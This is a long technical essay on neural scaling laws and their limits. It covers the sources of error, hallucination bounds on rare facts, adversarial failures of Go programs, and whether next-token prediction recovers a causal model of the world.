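The cleanest way to separate approximation error from the other sources of error is to remove it. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, did this with CIFAR-10. He split the images into two sets, trained a small network (the teacher) on one set, and used it to label the other. He then trained student networks of many widths on different numbers of the teacher-labeled images. The largest student was eight times as wide as the teacher and had about 64 times as many weights. A student at least as wide as the teacher can copy it exactly by setting its spare weights to zero, so the hypothesis class of each such student contained the true function. The labels also contained no noise, so the lowest possible error was zero.

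The error still fell roughly as a power of the number of examples, whether the students were narrower or wider than the teacher, and it never dropped suddenly to zero. It eventually levelled off as either the amount of data or the size of the students increased, and this began before the students were as wide as the teacher.

Rosenfeld attributes the power law to uncertainty about which function produced the labels (estimation error) and the plateau to a failure of learning (optimization error). Neither can be approximation error for the wide students, so a power law followed by a plateau is not evidence of misspecification.

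He goes further and argues that deep learning in practice is limited neither by noise nor by realizability. I don't think the experiment supports that for language models. His student networks trained on at most tens of thousands of images, and many had more than enough capacity to fit them, whereas an overtrained language model has thousands of training tokens for every weight. The students also stopped benefiting from extra width before they reached the teacher's width, but language models have kept improving with size across several orders of magnitude. If extra width mostly helped by making training easier, the largest students should have benefited too. The comparison between small image classifiers and language models is loose, but it suggests that much of the size term in language is a real limit on what the networks can represent.

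### A truth outside the class, and other laws

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, work out the opposite case, in which the truth is always outside the class. An infinitely wide network produces yes/no labels, and a learner with n hidden units tries to predict them. For a truth of complexity K and inputs of d numbers, they bound the learner's average extra loss over T examples by

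$$\underbrace{\frac{dK\ln(1+\frac nK)\left(\ln(36eTK)+\frac2d\ln 2n\right)}{2T}}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{\frac{3K}{n}}_{\text{misspecification}}$$

For a learner with 10,000 units, d = 10 and K = 100, the estimation part is about 0.058 nats after a million examples and the misspecification part is 0.03. After a hundred million examples, the estimation part drops to about 0.0007 and the misspecification part stays at 0.03. This is an upper bound for a simple network with ideal inference, and its misspecification part falls much faster with size than in real language models. But the bound has the same structure as the Chinchilla law, and here the part that more data can't remove comes from the restricted class by construction.

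The two terms might not simply add up. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a law in which only the larger one counts:

$$L(N,D)=H+\max\!\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}},\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)$$

H is the entropy of the output given the input. For the overtrained model with 8 billion weights, this formula with the refitted terms puts the loss 0.173 nats above the floor, and more text would not lower it. Under the additive law, unlimited text would lower the loss by 0.032 nats. Majumdar presents the additive law as the special case where the two terms balance, but the sum of two equal terms is twice their maximum, so the laws agree there only up to a constant factor.

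Majumdar's law rests on assumptions about how quickly the statistical patterns in text weaken from the strongest to the weakest. He says the refitted exponents are consistent with these assumptions, because the ratio of the size exponent to the data exponent, 0.95, is what his formula gives for a moderately steep fall-off. By my calculation, the fall-off would have to be so steep that, with his architectural factor set to 1, the second-strongest pattern would be over 600,000 times weaker than the strongest. The standard errors on the exponents allow a much gentler fall-off, so this doesn't refute the theory, but the agreement is little support for it.

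There is better evidence that size and data interact in some way. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the additive formula failed on them. All five had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per weight, and some had losses up to 70% higher than models trained with similar compute. *Skaling* (2026) compares the additive law with one that couples size and data. On one collection of training runs, the coupled law's error was 0.47 when extrapolating to larger models and 0.88 when extrapolating to more data, against 1.48 and 1.98 for the additive law. If the terms are coupled, the 0.17 nats are not due to size alone, and the split between size and data is less exact than the Chinchilla formula suggests.

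Under both the additive law and the maximum law, heavy overtraining removes the loss caused by too little text. The loss caused by the network's size and the way it was trained remains, which makes the misfit of the model class easier to see. If the refit's constant is the entropy, the model with 8 billion weights would still be about 0.17 nats per token from the true distribution after unlimited text. That gap is under 9% of the model's total loss, but an ideal judge who knew the true distribution would need, on average, only about 27 tokens of real text to favor that distribution over the model by a hundred to one.

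## Can a low average loss hide large errors on rare cases?

A language model's reducible loss is an average over many tokens, so it can be small even when the model is badly wrong about a few of them. Suppose a model is 20 nats worse than the true distribution on one token in a million and matches it exactly on the rest. Its average KL divergence is 0.00002 nats per token, thousands of times smaller than the 0.17 nats of loss due to model size that the refitted Chinchilla law predicts for a model with 8 billion weights. No loss curve is precise enough to reveal it. But if the context of that rare token leaves only one possible continuation, a gap of 20 nats means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about two in a billion.

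Markov's inequality limits how common large errors can be. KL divergence is never negative, so if it averages ε over all contexts, at most a fraction ε/t of them can have a divergence of t or more. A larger fraction would push the average above ε by itself. The table shows this bound for the 0.17 nats above and for 0.02 nats, the gap at which Henighan and colleagues called image models nearly perfect.

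| KL divergence in a context | Probability given to the right token, if only one is possible | Largest share of contexts, average gap 0.17 | Largest share of contexts, average gap 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.69 or more | 50% or less | 25% | 2.9% |
| 2.3 or more | 10% or less | 7.4% | 0.87% |
| 4.6 or more | 1% or less | 3.7% | 0.43% |
| 20 or more | 0.0000002% or less | 0.85% | 0.1% |

These are upper limits, since the gap could also be spread evenly over all contexts. Contexts that never occur in the text don't count toward the average, so the average doesn't limit the errors there. To find out how the errors are spread, we need to know what models leave unlearned.

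### What larger models have left to learn

One explanation of scaling laws implies that the errors are very concentrated. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from the idea that predicting text takes a huge number of separate facts and skills, such as continuing a numbered list. A network either has a given skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. If the share of samples that need the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), a network with the first n skills has a loss of about

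$$L_n\approx a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

Here a is the loss on a sample when the network has the skill it needs, and b is the loss when it doesn't. The zeta function ζ only makes the shares add up to one. If every skill uses the same number of weights, n grows in proportion to network size, and the loss follows a power law in that size.

For example, if α is 0.35, close to the Chinchilla exponent for size, and the network has a million skills, about 0.66% of samples need a skill it lacks. If the gap is 3 nats on each of those samples and zero on the rest, the average gap is 0.02 nats. Even the most common missing skill is needed only once in about 440 million samples, so no single one matters much to the average, but there are infinitely many of them.

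Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that works this way, with 500 subtasks of decreasing frequency. In each one, the network had to work out whether three particular bits contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different scales for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly.

Real language models fit this picture less neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model gave them probabilities between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000. The measurement doesn't separate tokens that the model gets wrong from tokens that nobody could predict. For example, a surname that could have been any of a hundred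 has a high loss even under the true distribution.

Most tokens improved gradually over several model sizes instead of all at once. The quantization model can explain this if such tokens depend on several skills. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process may be the simpler explanation. In that case, the errors would be less concentrated than in the example above.

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, keep the long tail but distinguish between reasons for not having learned a pattern. They write the reducible loss as

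$$\Delta L=\sum_k p_k\,q_k,$$

where p_k is the frequency of pattern k and q_k runs from 0 (mastered) to 1 (not learned at all). In their theory, q_k jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 at some cutoff, and more resources move the cutoff further into the tail. When data is the limit, the patterns beyond the cutoff are mostly ones that the training text doesn't contain. When size is the limit, they are patterns that the text may well contain but that the network has no room for. The tightest limit sets the loss, as in Majumdar's law. For the overtrained model with 8 billion weights, this implies that most of the remaining errors concern things that are in its training data.

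We can check these theories against the exponents in the refitted Chinchilla law, which are 0.348 for size and 0.366 for data. Michaud and colleagues predict a data exponent of α/(α+1), or 0.26, which is too low. Zou and colleagues let the cutoff grow more slowly than the number of weights, as N^γ. Their theory matches both exponents if γ is about 0.6, but this isn't much of a test because the theory has two adjustable parameters and only two numbers to fit. They measured a similar γ, 0.53, in an experiment on artificial data whose frequencies they had set.

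In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) attribute the remaining loss to clues far back in the text, which needn't concern rare subjects. They measured how the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. In a finite training set, sampling noise hides the weakest correlations, so a model can learn to use clues only up to a certain distance back, and training on more text extends that distance. They also measured how the entropy of the next token falls as the predictor sees more of the preceding text. On a collection of synthetic short stories, these two trends had exponents of 0.88 and 0.325. The theory gives a data exponent of 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or 0.185, for the stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Both agree reasonably well with the loss curves of small transformers the researchers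 trained from scratch.

Under this theory, a model can be wrong even on an ordinary subject if the useful clue is too far back in the passage. In the short stories, doubling the distance over which a model can use clues takes about 3.4 times as much training text. Cagnetta and colleagues tested distances of only a few tens of tokens, so the theory may not describe models that read 100,000 tokens at once. They also cite experiments, such as some on random walks on graphs, in which power laws appeared although the data had no power-law structure. A power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence that the remaining errors are in a long tail of rare patterns, and direct tests on rare facts are more informative.

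### Rare facts

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why learning rare cases can require memorizing labels, including some that are nearly useless. Suppose a learner has to classify photographs of birds, and some kinds of bird appear only once among its n training examples. Memorizing the label of such a kind is nearly useless if the kind is extremely rare, but will probably help later if it makes up about one in n of all photographs. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the learner's best policy is to memorize the label in both.

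His numerical example has 50,000 items and 50,000 samples, and the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are then of items that appear exactly once. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these samples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. This gap depends on a long tail, and disappears if few items have a frequency near 1/n, where n is the number of samples.

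A language model has far too few weights to store all its training text, and by Feldman's argument, leaving some out hurts accuracy most on rare cases. He uses the same argument to explain why compressing a model hurts accuracy more for some subgroups than for others. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare features. Memorized examples can help a model handle these combinations, so leaving examples out would hurt accuracy there too.

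Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) made the classic measurement for language models in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough, since only 60% of 300 sampled documents contained anything relevant to the question.

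Rare questions do not seem to be harder in themselves, since people who were given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data. This is good evidence that training on relevant documents improves accuracy, although the second model also trained on about 30% less text.

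These accuracies are out of date, because training sets have grown from hundreds of billions of tokens to about 15 trillion. Recent theory suggests that the dependence on frequency is more durable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider questions whose answers follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of private individuals. They show that any training algorithm will, with a probability of at least 99%, produce a model whose rate of false answers is at least

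$$\text{sr}-\frac{2}{M}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

N is the number of training examples, sr is the share of them whose question appears exactly once, and M is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which for birthdays is 364. δ measures miscalibration at one probability threshold, by comparing how often the model assigns a probability above that threshold to real text and to its own output. Training on log loss tends to make δ small.

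The argument relies on Alan Turing's idea that the share of samples appearing exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next sample will be new. Given a new name, a calibrated model has to spread its probability over all the dates, nearly all of which are wrong. If 20% of 100 million training examples are about birthdays mentioned once, and δ is zero, the lower bound on the error rate is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient calibrated algorithm with an error rate of at most about 20%, so the bound is nearly tight.

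These errors barely change the average loss. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a birthday, and a model has to guess blindly on 20% of them. The loss on each guess is ln 365, or 5.9 nats, but the average rises by only about 0.00001 nats per token, so a model can be nearly perfect on average and still get a fifth of birthdays wrong.

These errors come from missing data, so they aren't approximation errors. Kalai and colleagues derive a separate bound for errors caused by the hypothesis class, and illustrate it with a model that predicts each word from the previous two. Such a model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

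An earlier version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), found no statistical reason for models to make up facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data. BLOOM nevertheless missed about three quarters of the questions with around ten relevant documents. Missing data can explain only some of those failures, since a few of the documents would usually have contained the answer. The rest must come from the size of the network or the way it was trained, which is roughly the explanation in *Effective Frontiers*.

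False answers are also avoidable. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), an empirical follow-up, describes the same tradeoff, in which perfect calibration on rare facts can force a model to give some probability to unseen completions, including false ones.

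### Superhuman Go programs

The rare cases so far have come up by chance, but an opponent can look for them and make them common. In 2022, researchers did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself and chooses each move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It is far better than any human player.

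Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then losing the whole group. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting already well above human level, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million. Amateurs can beat the attacker. Strong human players can learn its trick and use it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs consistently.

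Ring-shaped groups like these presumably come up so rarely in self-play that mishandling them adds almost nothing to KataGo's average loss, but they come up in nearly every game against an opponent who knows about the weakness. Wang and colleagues expected Go programs to be hard to attack because Go is competitive, so a program that plays well on average ought to play well against a hostile opponent.

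Researchers then tried to repair the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training, at first in 0.08% of self-play games and later in a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues themselves ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. Each repaired program usually beat the attacks it had trained against, so they trained new attackers:

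| Repaired program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Another ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | An attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
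| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A new attacker | 512 | 81% |

The new attacker in the last row used less than 5% of the defender's training compute. As a third repair, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the architecture was the cause of the weakness. Ring attacks beat that program too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents like itself may learn a way of judging groups that fails on rings.

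The defended Go networks learned to handle each attack they saw, so some setting of the weights handles it. The results therefore don't show that the right moves are outside the network's hypothesis class. But the networks failed to learn the general idea, which also covers variations that people find about equally easy to defend against.

### Do scale and retrieval fix rare errors?

The best evidence that a low average loss does not hide a group of poorly learned examples comes from Henighan and colleagues, who measured the loss on each of a thousand test images. Even on the hardest 1% of images, the loss fell along much the same curve as on the rest. The researchers expected other kinds of data to behave the same way.

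This is evidence against a crude version of the worry, in which the model fails to improve on whole categories of ordinary input, but it can't rule out rare failures. If a kind of image makes up one in 10,000 images, a random sample of a thousand has only about a 10% chance of including one. The loss on each image is also several thousand nats, so an error of 20 nats on one token would barely change it.

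Larger models cover more of the tail. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was more than four times as accurate as the smallest, which had 560 million weights. On rare questions, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, but so slowly that Kandpal and colleagues estimated a model would need more than 10^18 weights to match people. That estimate is a poor forecast because it extends a trend measured over a 300-fold range of sizes by a further factor of several million, but it shows how slowly that family of models was improving on rare questions. In the quantization model with α at 0.35, a network has to learn ten times as many skills to cut the share of samples it can't handle by 55%.

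Looking facts up takes far fewer resources than storing them in the network. When Kandpal and colleagues gave language models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, accuracy rose dramatically, most of all on rare questions. A simple search engine that picked three paragraphs also helped at every level of rarity, although it was slightly worse at finding documents on rare subjects. Retrieval is therefore a strong remedy for facts that someone has written down. It helps less with the Go attack, where the network misjudged a position even though it had the whole board as input. KataGo's own search, which is also a kind of tool, lowered the attacker's success rate but did not remove the weakness.

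### From a good average to a good answer on every input

If the average KL divergence is ε, the divergence on a context that makes up a share p of the data can be as large as ε/p. To guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats on every context that makes up at least a billionth of the data, the average would have to fall to 10^−10 nats. In the refitted Chinchilla law, the size term reaches that value at about 3 × 10^36 weights. A low average therefore supports claims about every input only under further assumptions.

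The most promising assumption is that rare inputs follow the same rules as common ones. A network that has learned to add will get sums right that nobody has written down, so its performance on common sums is evidence about its performance on rare ones. Feldman makes a limited version of this assumption, that learning one example from a group improves predictions on the rest of the group. The assumption fails for birthdays, because one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. It should have held in Go, since the rules of capture are the same for rings as for any other group of stones, but the network didn't learn to treat them the same way.

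For the average gap to stay small in use, the inputs must also resemble the training data. If no context is more than c times as common in use as in the training data, the average gap in use is at most cε. With ε = 0.17 nats per token and c = 10, this bound is 1.7 nats per token. An opponent who chooses the inputs can make c as large as they like, so the bound guarantees nothing against them.

Finally, a model can't be accurate on every input, because it can't feasibly compute some answers, such as the factors of the 600-digit product of two primes. A more modest goal is for the model to recognize the inputs on which it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest changing how benchmarks score answers, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident and deducting nine points for a mistake. Training on log loss also encourages appropriate uncertainty,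 but only on the contexts in the training data and in proportion to how often they occur. It therefore provides almost no incentive on inputs as rare as ring-shaped groups are in self-play.

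## Does matching the training distribution mean matching the world behind it?

If a language model had zero KL divergence from its training distribution on every context, its hypothesis class would contain the true distribution of the text, and it would predict that text as well as any reader could. It could still be wrong about the world the text describes, because the training distribution only determines how often each continuation follows each context.

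### The barometer and the storm

When air pressure drops, a barometer falls, and a storm often follows. A storm is therefore more likely when the barometer has fallen, even though the barometer's fall doesn't cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits this example to Jeffrey (1969).

Suppose a log records only whether a barometer's needle fell each day and whether a storm followed. The needle falls on 20% of days. Storms follow on 75% of those days and on 5% of the others. In one causal model, low pressure causes both the falling needle and the storm, while in another, the falling needle causes the storm.

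| Situation | Storm probability if pressure causes both | Storm probability if the needle causes storms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The needle falls by itself | 75% | 75% |
| The needle stays up by itself | 5% | 5% |
| Someone pushes the needle down on a random day | 19% | 75% |
| Someone holds the needle up on a random day | 19% | 5% |

The 19% is the overall share of stormy days (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.05). Both models have a KL divergence of zero from the log, so a longer log or a larger network would not help a learner choose between them. Approximation, estimation and optimization error all measure loss on the log, so none of them includes the mistake of choosing the wrong model.

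Recording more variables can help. If the log included the pressure and the needle sometimes stuck, storms would be equally common on low-pressure days whether or not the needle fell. This pattern, which Hans Reichenbach called "screening off", would count against the rival model, but it wouldn't settle the matter if the log left out another common cause.

Text is much richer than such a log, because people also write about experiments and explain why tampering with a barometer doesn't change the weather. A model that matched the distribution of all this writing would usually answer correctly that moving the needle has no effect on the weather. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that a model can predict tokens accurately without capturing how the world changes under intervention, and it hypothesizes that the training objective is part of the cause. That is clearly right for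 bare logs, but for text the problem is mostly limited to interventions that nobody has tried or described correctly.

### What the text leaves out

The entropy of text depends on what the predictor can see, so variation caused by anything the text omits counts as noise. If a diary records only whether there was a storm each day, and storms occur independently on 19% of days, a reader who always gives a storm a probability of 19% has a KL divergence of zero and an expected loss of 0.49 nats per entry, the lowest possible from the diary alone. With a barometer reading as well, the minimum would be 0.27 nats. The diarist, who saw the weather, has no uncertainty about the entry. The reader's predictions match the diary's distribution exactly but contain no information about air pressure.

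Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe the same situation for language models. They use θ for everything the writer knows that the model can't see, such as the writer's intentions or emotional state. The best prediction of a fourth word from the first three averages over θ:

$$P(\text{fourth word}\mid\text{first three})=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid\text{first three})\;P(\text{fourth word}\mid\text{first three and }\theta)$$

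Training fits the left-hand side directly, without anyone specifying θ, so the loss can reach its floor while θ remains unknown. But to reach that floor, the model must use any clues about θ in the earlier words as well as an ideal reader would.

### Learning to act from someone else's records

A model that predicts an expert's actions perfectly can still fail when it acts in the expert's place. Ortega and colleagues show this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told which box has the prize always opens that one. The records include only which box the expert opened and what was inside, so every record has a prize.

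A model of these records gives each box a probability of one half and then predicts a prize with certainty, which is exactly right for predicting the expert. If the model uses the same probabilities to pick a box itself, it picks at random and has a one-half chance of finding the prize, but it still predicts a prize with certainty. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because it depended on the prize's location, and the model wrongly treats its own random choice as the same kind of evidence.

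To correct the error, the model has to treat its own action as an intervention, which changes what happens next but is not evidence about what was already true. That requires knowing the causal structure. Ortega and colleagues point out that certainty would be correct if the prize were placed in whichever box the player chose. The records would look the same in both cases.

The mistake can get worse over repeated choices. In another of their examples, a player repeatedly chooses among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that imitates the expert starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it picks machine 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own pick as evidence, the probability that machine 3 is the best rises to 33%, because the pick is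 six times as likely if machine 3 is the best, while the failure is a third as likely. If it treats the pick as an intervention, the probability falls to 8%. In one simulated run, an imitator that made this mistake chose the same wrong machine 19 times out of 20.

Ortega and colleagues emphasize that this bias exists "no matter how expressive the agent model is and how much data is available", but it disappears if the observations reveal what the expert knew. If the boxes were transparent and the records showed their contents, the model could simply copy the expert. Many practical tasks are probably close to this, since a long enough document or conversation usually makes the writer's situation fairly clear.

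### Street maps and board games

Sequence models can also fail to learn a world whose rules are fully visible in the data. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied worlds with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as street maps and board games. They proved that a model has recovered such a world if, after every legal sequence, it gives positive probability to exactly the legal next steps. A model that only comes close to meeting this condition is not guaranteed to have recovered the world.

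They illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the grid is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven encodes nothing about the board, but with 1,000 rows it still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions. If the players choose at random among the columns with room left, the KL divergence between their move probabilities and the model's averages about 0.02 nats per move. Henighan and colleagues called their image models nearly perfect at about this KL divergence.

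For a more realistic test, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They based the routes on taxi trips and generated three kinds: shortest paths, shortest paths with the street lengths randomly altered, and random walks. To test whether a model had learned the map, they checked whether it accepted the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, since the same continuations are legal after both. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

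| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Pairs treated alike | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detour at 10% of turns | Valid routes, detour at 75% of turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 10% | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | nearly 100% | 5% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 51% |

The shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But with detours at 1% of turns, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% to 66%. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map contained streets with impossible orientations and was much further from the real one than a map built from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate.

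The pair test is strict, because a single continuation that the model accepts after one route and rejects after the other counts as a failure. It also depends on a cutoff, since a turn counts as accepted if its probability is above 1%. The detour test needs no cutoff, and it also ranks the random-walk model far ahead of the others.

The detour failures have different explanations depending on the training data. Shortest paths never include a pointless turn, so a model could match them perfectly and still behave in any way after a detour, which is the same problem as with the expert's records. Random walks can include any legal turn, so an exact match would determine the street map. The random-walk model's errors therefore show only that it did not match its training distribution exactly.

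An adversary can expose similar errors in chess. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on records of chess games, then tested whether an opponent playing only legal moves could lead them to make an illegal one. One model, trained to predict the next token on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the moves to which the model gave the highest probability, in 67% against random moves, and in 97% against an attacker that chose each move to provoke an illegal reply. None of the 24 models was fully reliable. However, the choice of data and training method made a large difference, and the models had only 86 million weights.

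### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict a planet's position without knowing about gravitational force, which Newton explained later. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained on orbits had learned about that force in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predicted positions were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

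They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. It predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. In a larger test, they fitted formulas to its predicted forces and got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and did not depend on distance. They got the correct law every time from a simple predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

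Missing information about the planets' masses can't fully explain the bad results in both of Vafa and colleagues' force tests. The simulation ignored the pull between planets, so a planet's mass has almost no effect on the positions, and even a perfect predictor of positions couldn't infer it. But the first test rescaled the forces within each sequence, which removes the effect of mass, and the larger test gave the model two true forces from every new system.

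Results for the board game Othello were more mixed. A transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues further trained such models to draw the board, the drawings were often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. The models had apparently learned only enough about the board to find legal moves. Yet learning to predict moves helped with other questions about the board. After the same further training, the transformer judged which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a network that started from scratch.

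All of these models were small and specialized. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small version of the force test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading general-purpose models in 2025. Each model received the positions in five solar systems and ten true force values per system, with no hint that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. A hint might have helped a lot, since Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data. The test is also weak evidence about today's models, which are much more capable.

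### When prediction or success requires a model of the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2023 essay *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators* that predicting text can take more intelligence than writing it. A line that gives a product of two primes and then the smaller prime is an extreme case, because the predictor has to factor a product that the writer could get by multiplying. Scientific papers are a less artificial example, since a predictor has to work out an experiment's result from the description of the method, while the researchers report what they observed.

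This is a good argument about what the training objective rewards. A model with zero KL divergence would have to infer everything the earlier text reveals about the writer and the world, which would sometimes take superhuman ability. But the argument doesn't show that trained networks reach that level. It also doesn't solve the barometer problem, because even a perfect predictor couldn't tell which of two causal models is right if both predict the same text.

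Success at achieving goals is stronger evidence that a system has a model of its environment. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove that a sufficiently capable agent's behaviour encodes the probabilities of what its actions will lead to. They assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
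- The probabilities of what each action leads to never change.
- Every state can be reached from every other, and there are at least two actions.
- For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof works by giving the agent choices and observing what it picks. Suppose one action is like flipping a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The agent chooses between two goals, getting at most k heads in 100 flips or getting more than k. A capable agent will choose the second goal when k is small and switch to the first when k is near 80, so the switching point reveals the coin's bias. Richens and colleagues give an algorithm that does this for every action in every state, using only the agent's choices. The estimates get more accurate as n grows or δ shrinks, and for any δ below 1, a large enough n makes them as accurate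 as desired.

They also tested the method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, which can be perfect without encoding any of the probabilities.

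This result doesn't conflict with the map experiments. The shortest-path models were good at only a narrow range of goals and failed when detours made the task more varied. The theorem implies that a navigator able to handle almost any sequence of stops and detours would have to encode the street map.

But the theorem assumes that the agent is competent, and a low loss on text doesn't establish that. It also assumes full observation, which excludes the hidden prize and the unrecorded air pressure, and fixed probabilities, which excludes other agents that learn. When δ is above zero or n is limited, the relative error in the probabilities of rare outcomes can be very large. The encoded model also covers only the effects of the agent's own actions. An agent that can push the barometer's needle has to know that this won't bring a storm, but Richens and colleagues show that without such an action,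 even an optimal agent needn't know whether one of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

### Is there a true next-token probability?

KL divergence compares a model's predictions with the true probability of each next token, but it isn't obvious that such a probability exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists of causation usually understand objective probabilities either as frequencies or as propensities, meaning tendencies built into the situation. Neither is easy to apply to a long passage of text. The passage has probably been written only once, so in the existing record its next token has a frequency of 100%. Its author may have had some tendency to continue differently, but nobody can recreate the situation repeatedly to measure it. We could instead use an ideal reader's probabilities, but these depend on what the reader already knows.

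Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, leave open whether true probabilities exist, and ask when a machine could be said to learn one. They require that its estimates converge to the true probability and that the machine can prove this from its data. Standard learning theory assumes that examples are independent draws from a single distribution. Kim and Kang call this assumption circular, because no finite record can establish it and it presupposes the structure that the machine is supposed to discover. They prove that both conditions can be met for sentences in a finite ideal corpus. The result seems right, but it covers the easiest case, because probabilities in a corpus fixed in advance can be found by counting.

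Much of the evidence about language models doesn't depend on a true probability. Researchers can measure the difference in log loss between two models on fresh text to see which one predicts better. They can also test calibration by checking whether about 80% of the tokens to which a model assigns 80% probability actually appear. But the claim that a model is 0.17 nats per token from the truth is meaningful only once someone has specified which distribution counts as the truth. With simulated data, such as the artificial images that Khorasani and colleagues generated, the researchers specify it themselves.

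### Training by interaction

Ordinary pretraining on text has no "explicit notion of action in the objective", according to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026). Researchers can add one by writing a goal, the agent's observations and its actions as a single sequence. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a model trained to predict the next token in many such sequences may learn both how agents behave and how their environments respond. The survey also describes systems that use a language model to simulate the results of actions on web pages, and work that uses reinforcement learning to make these predictions more accurate.

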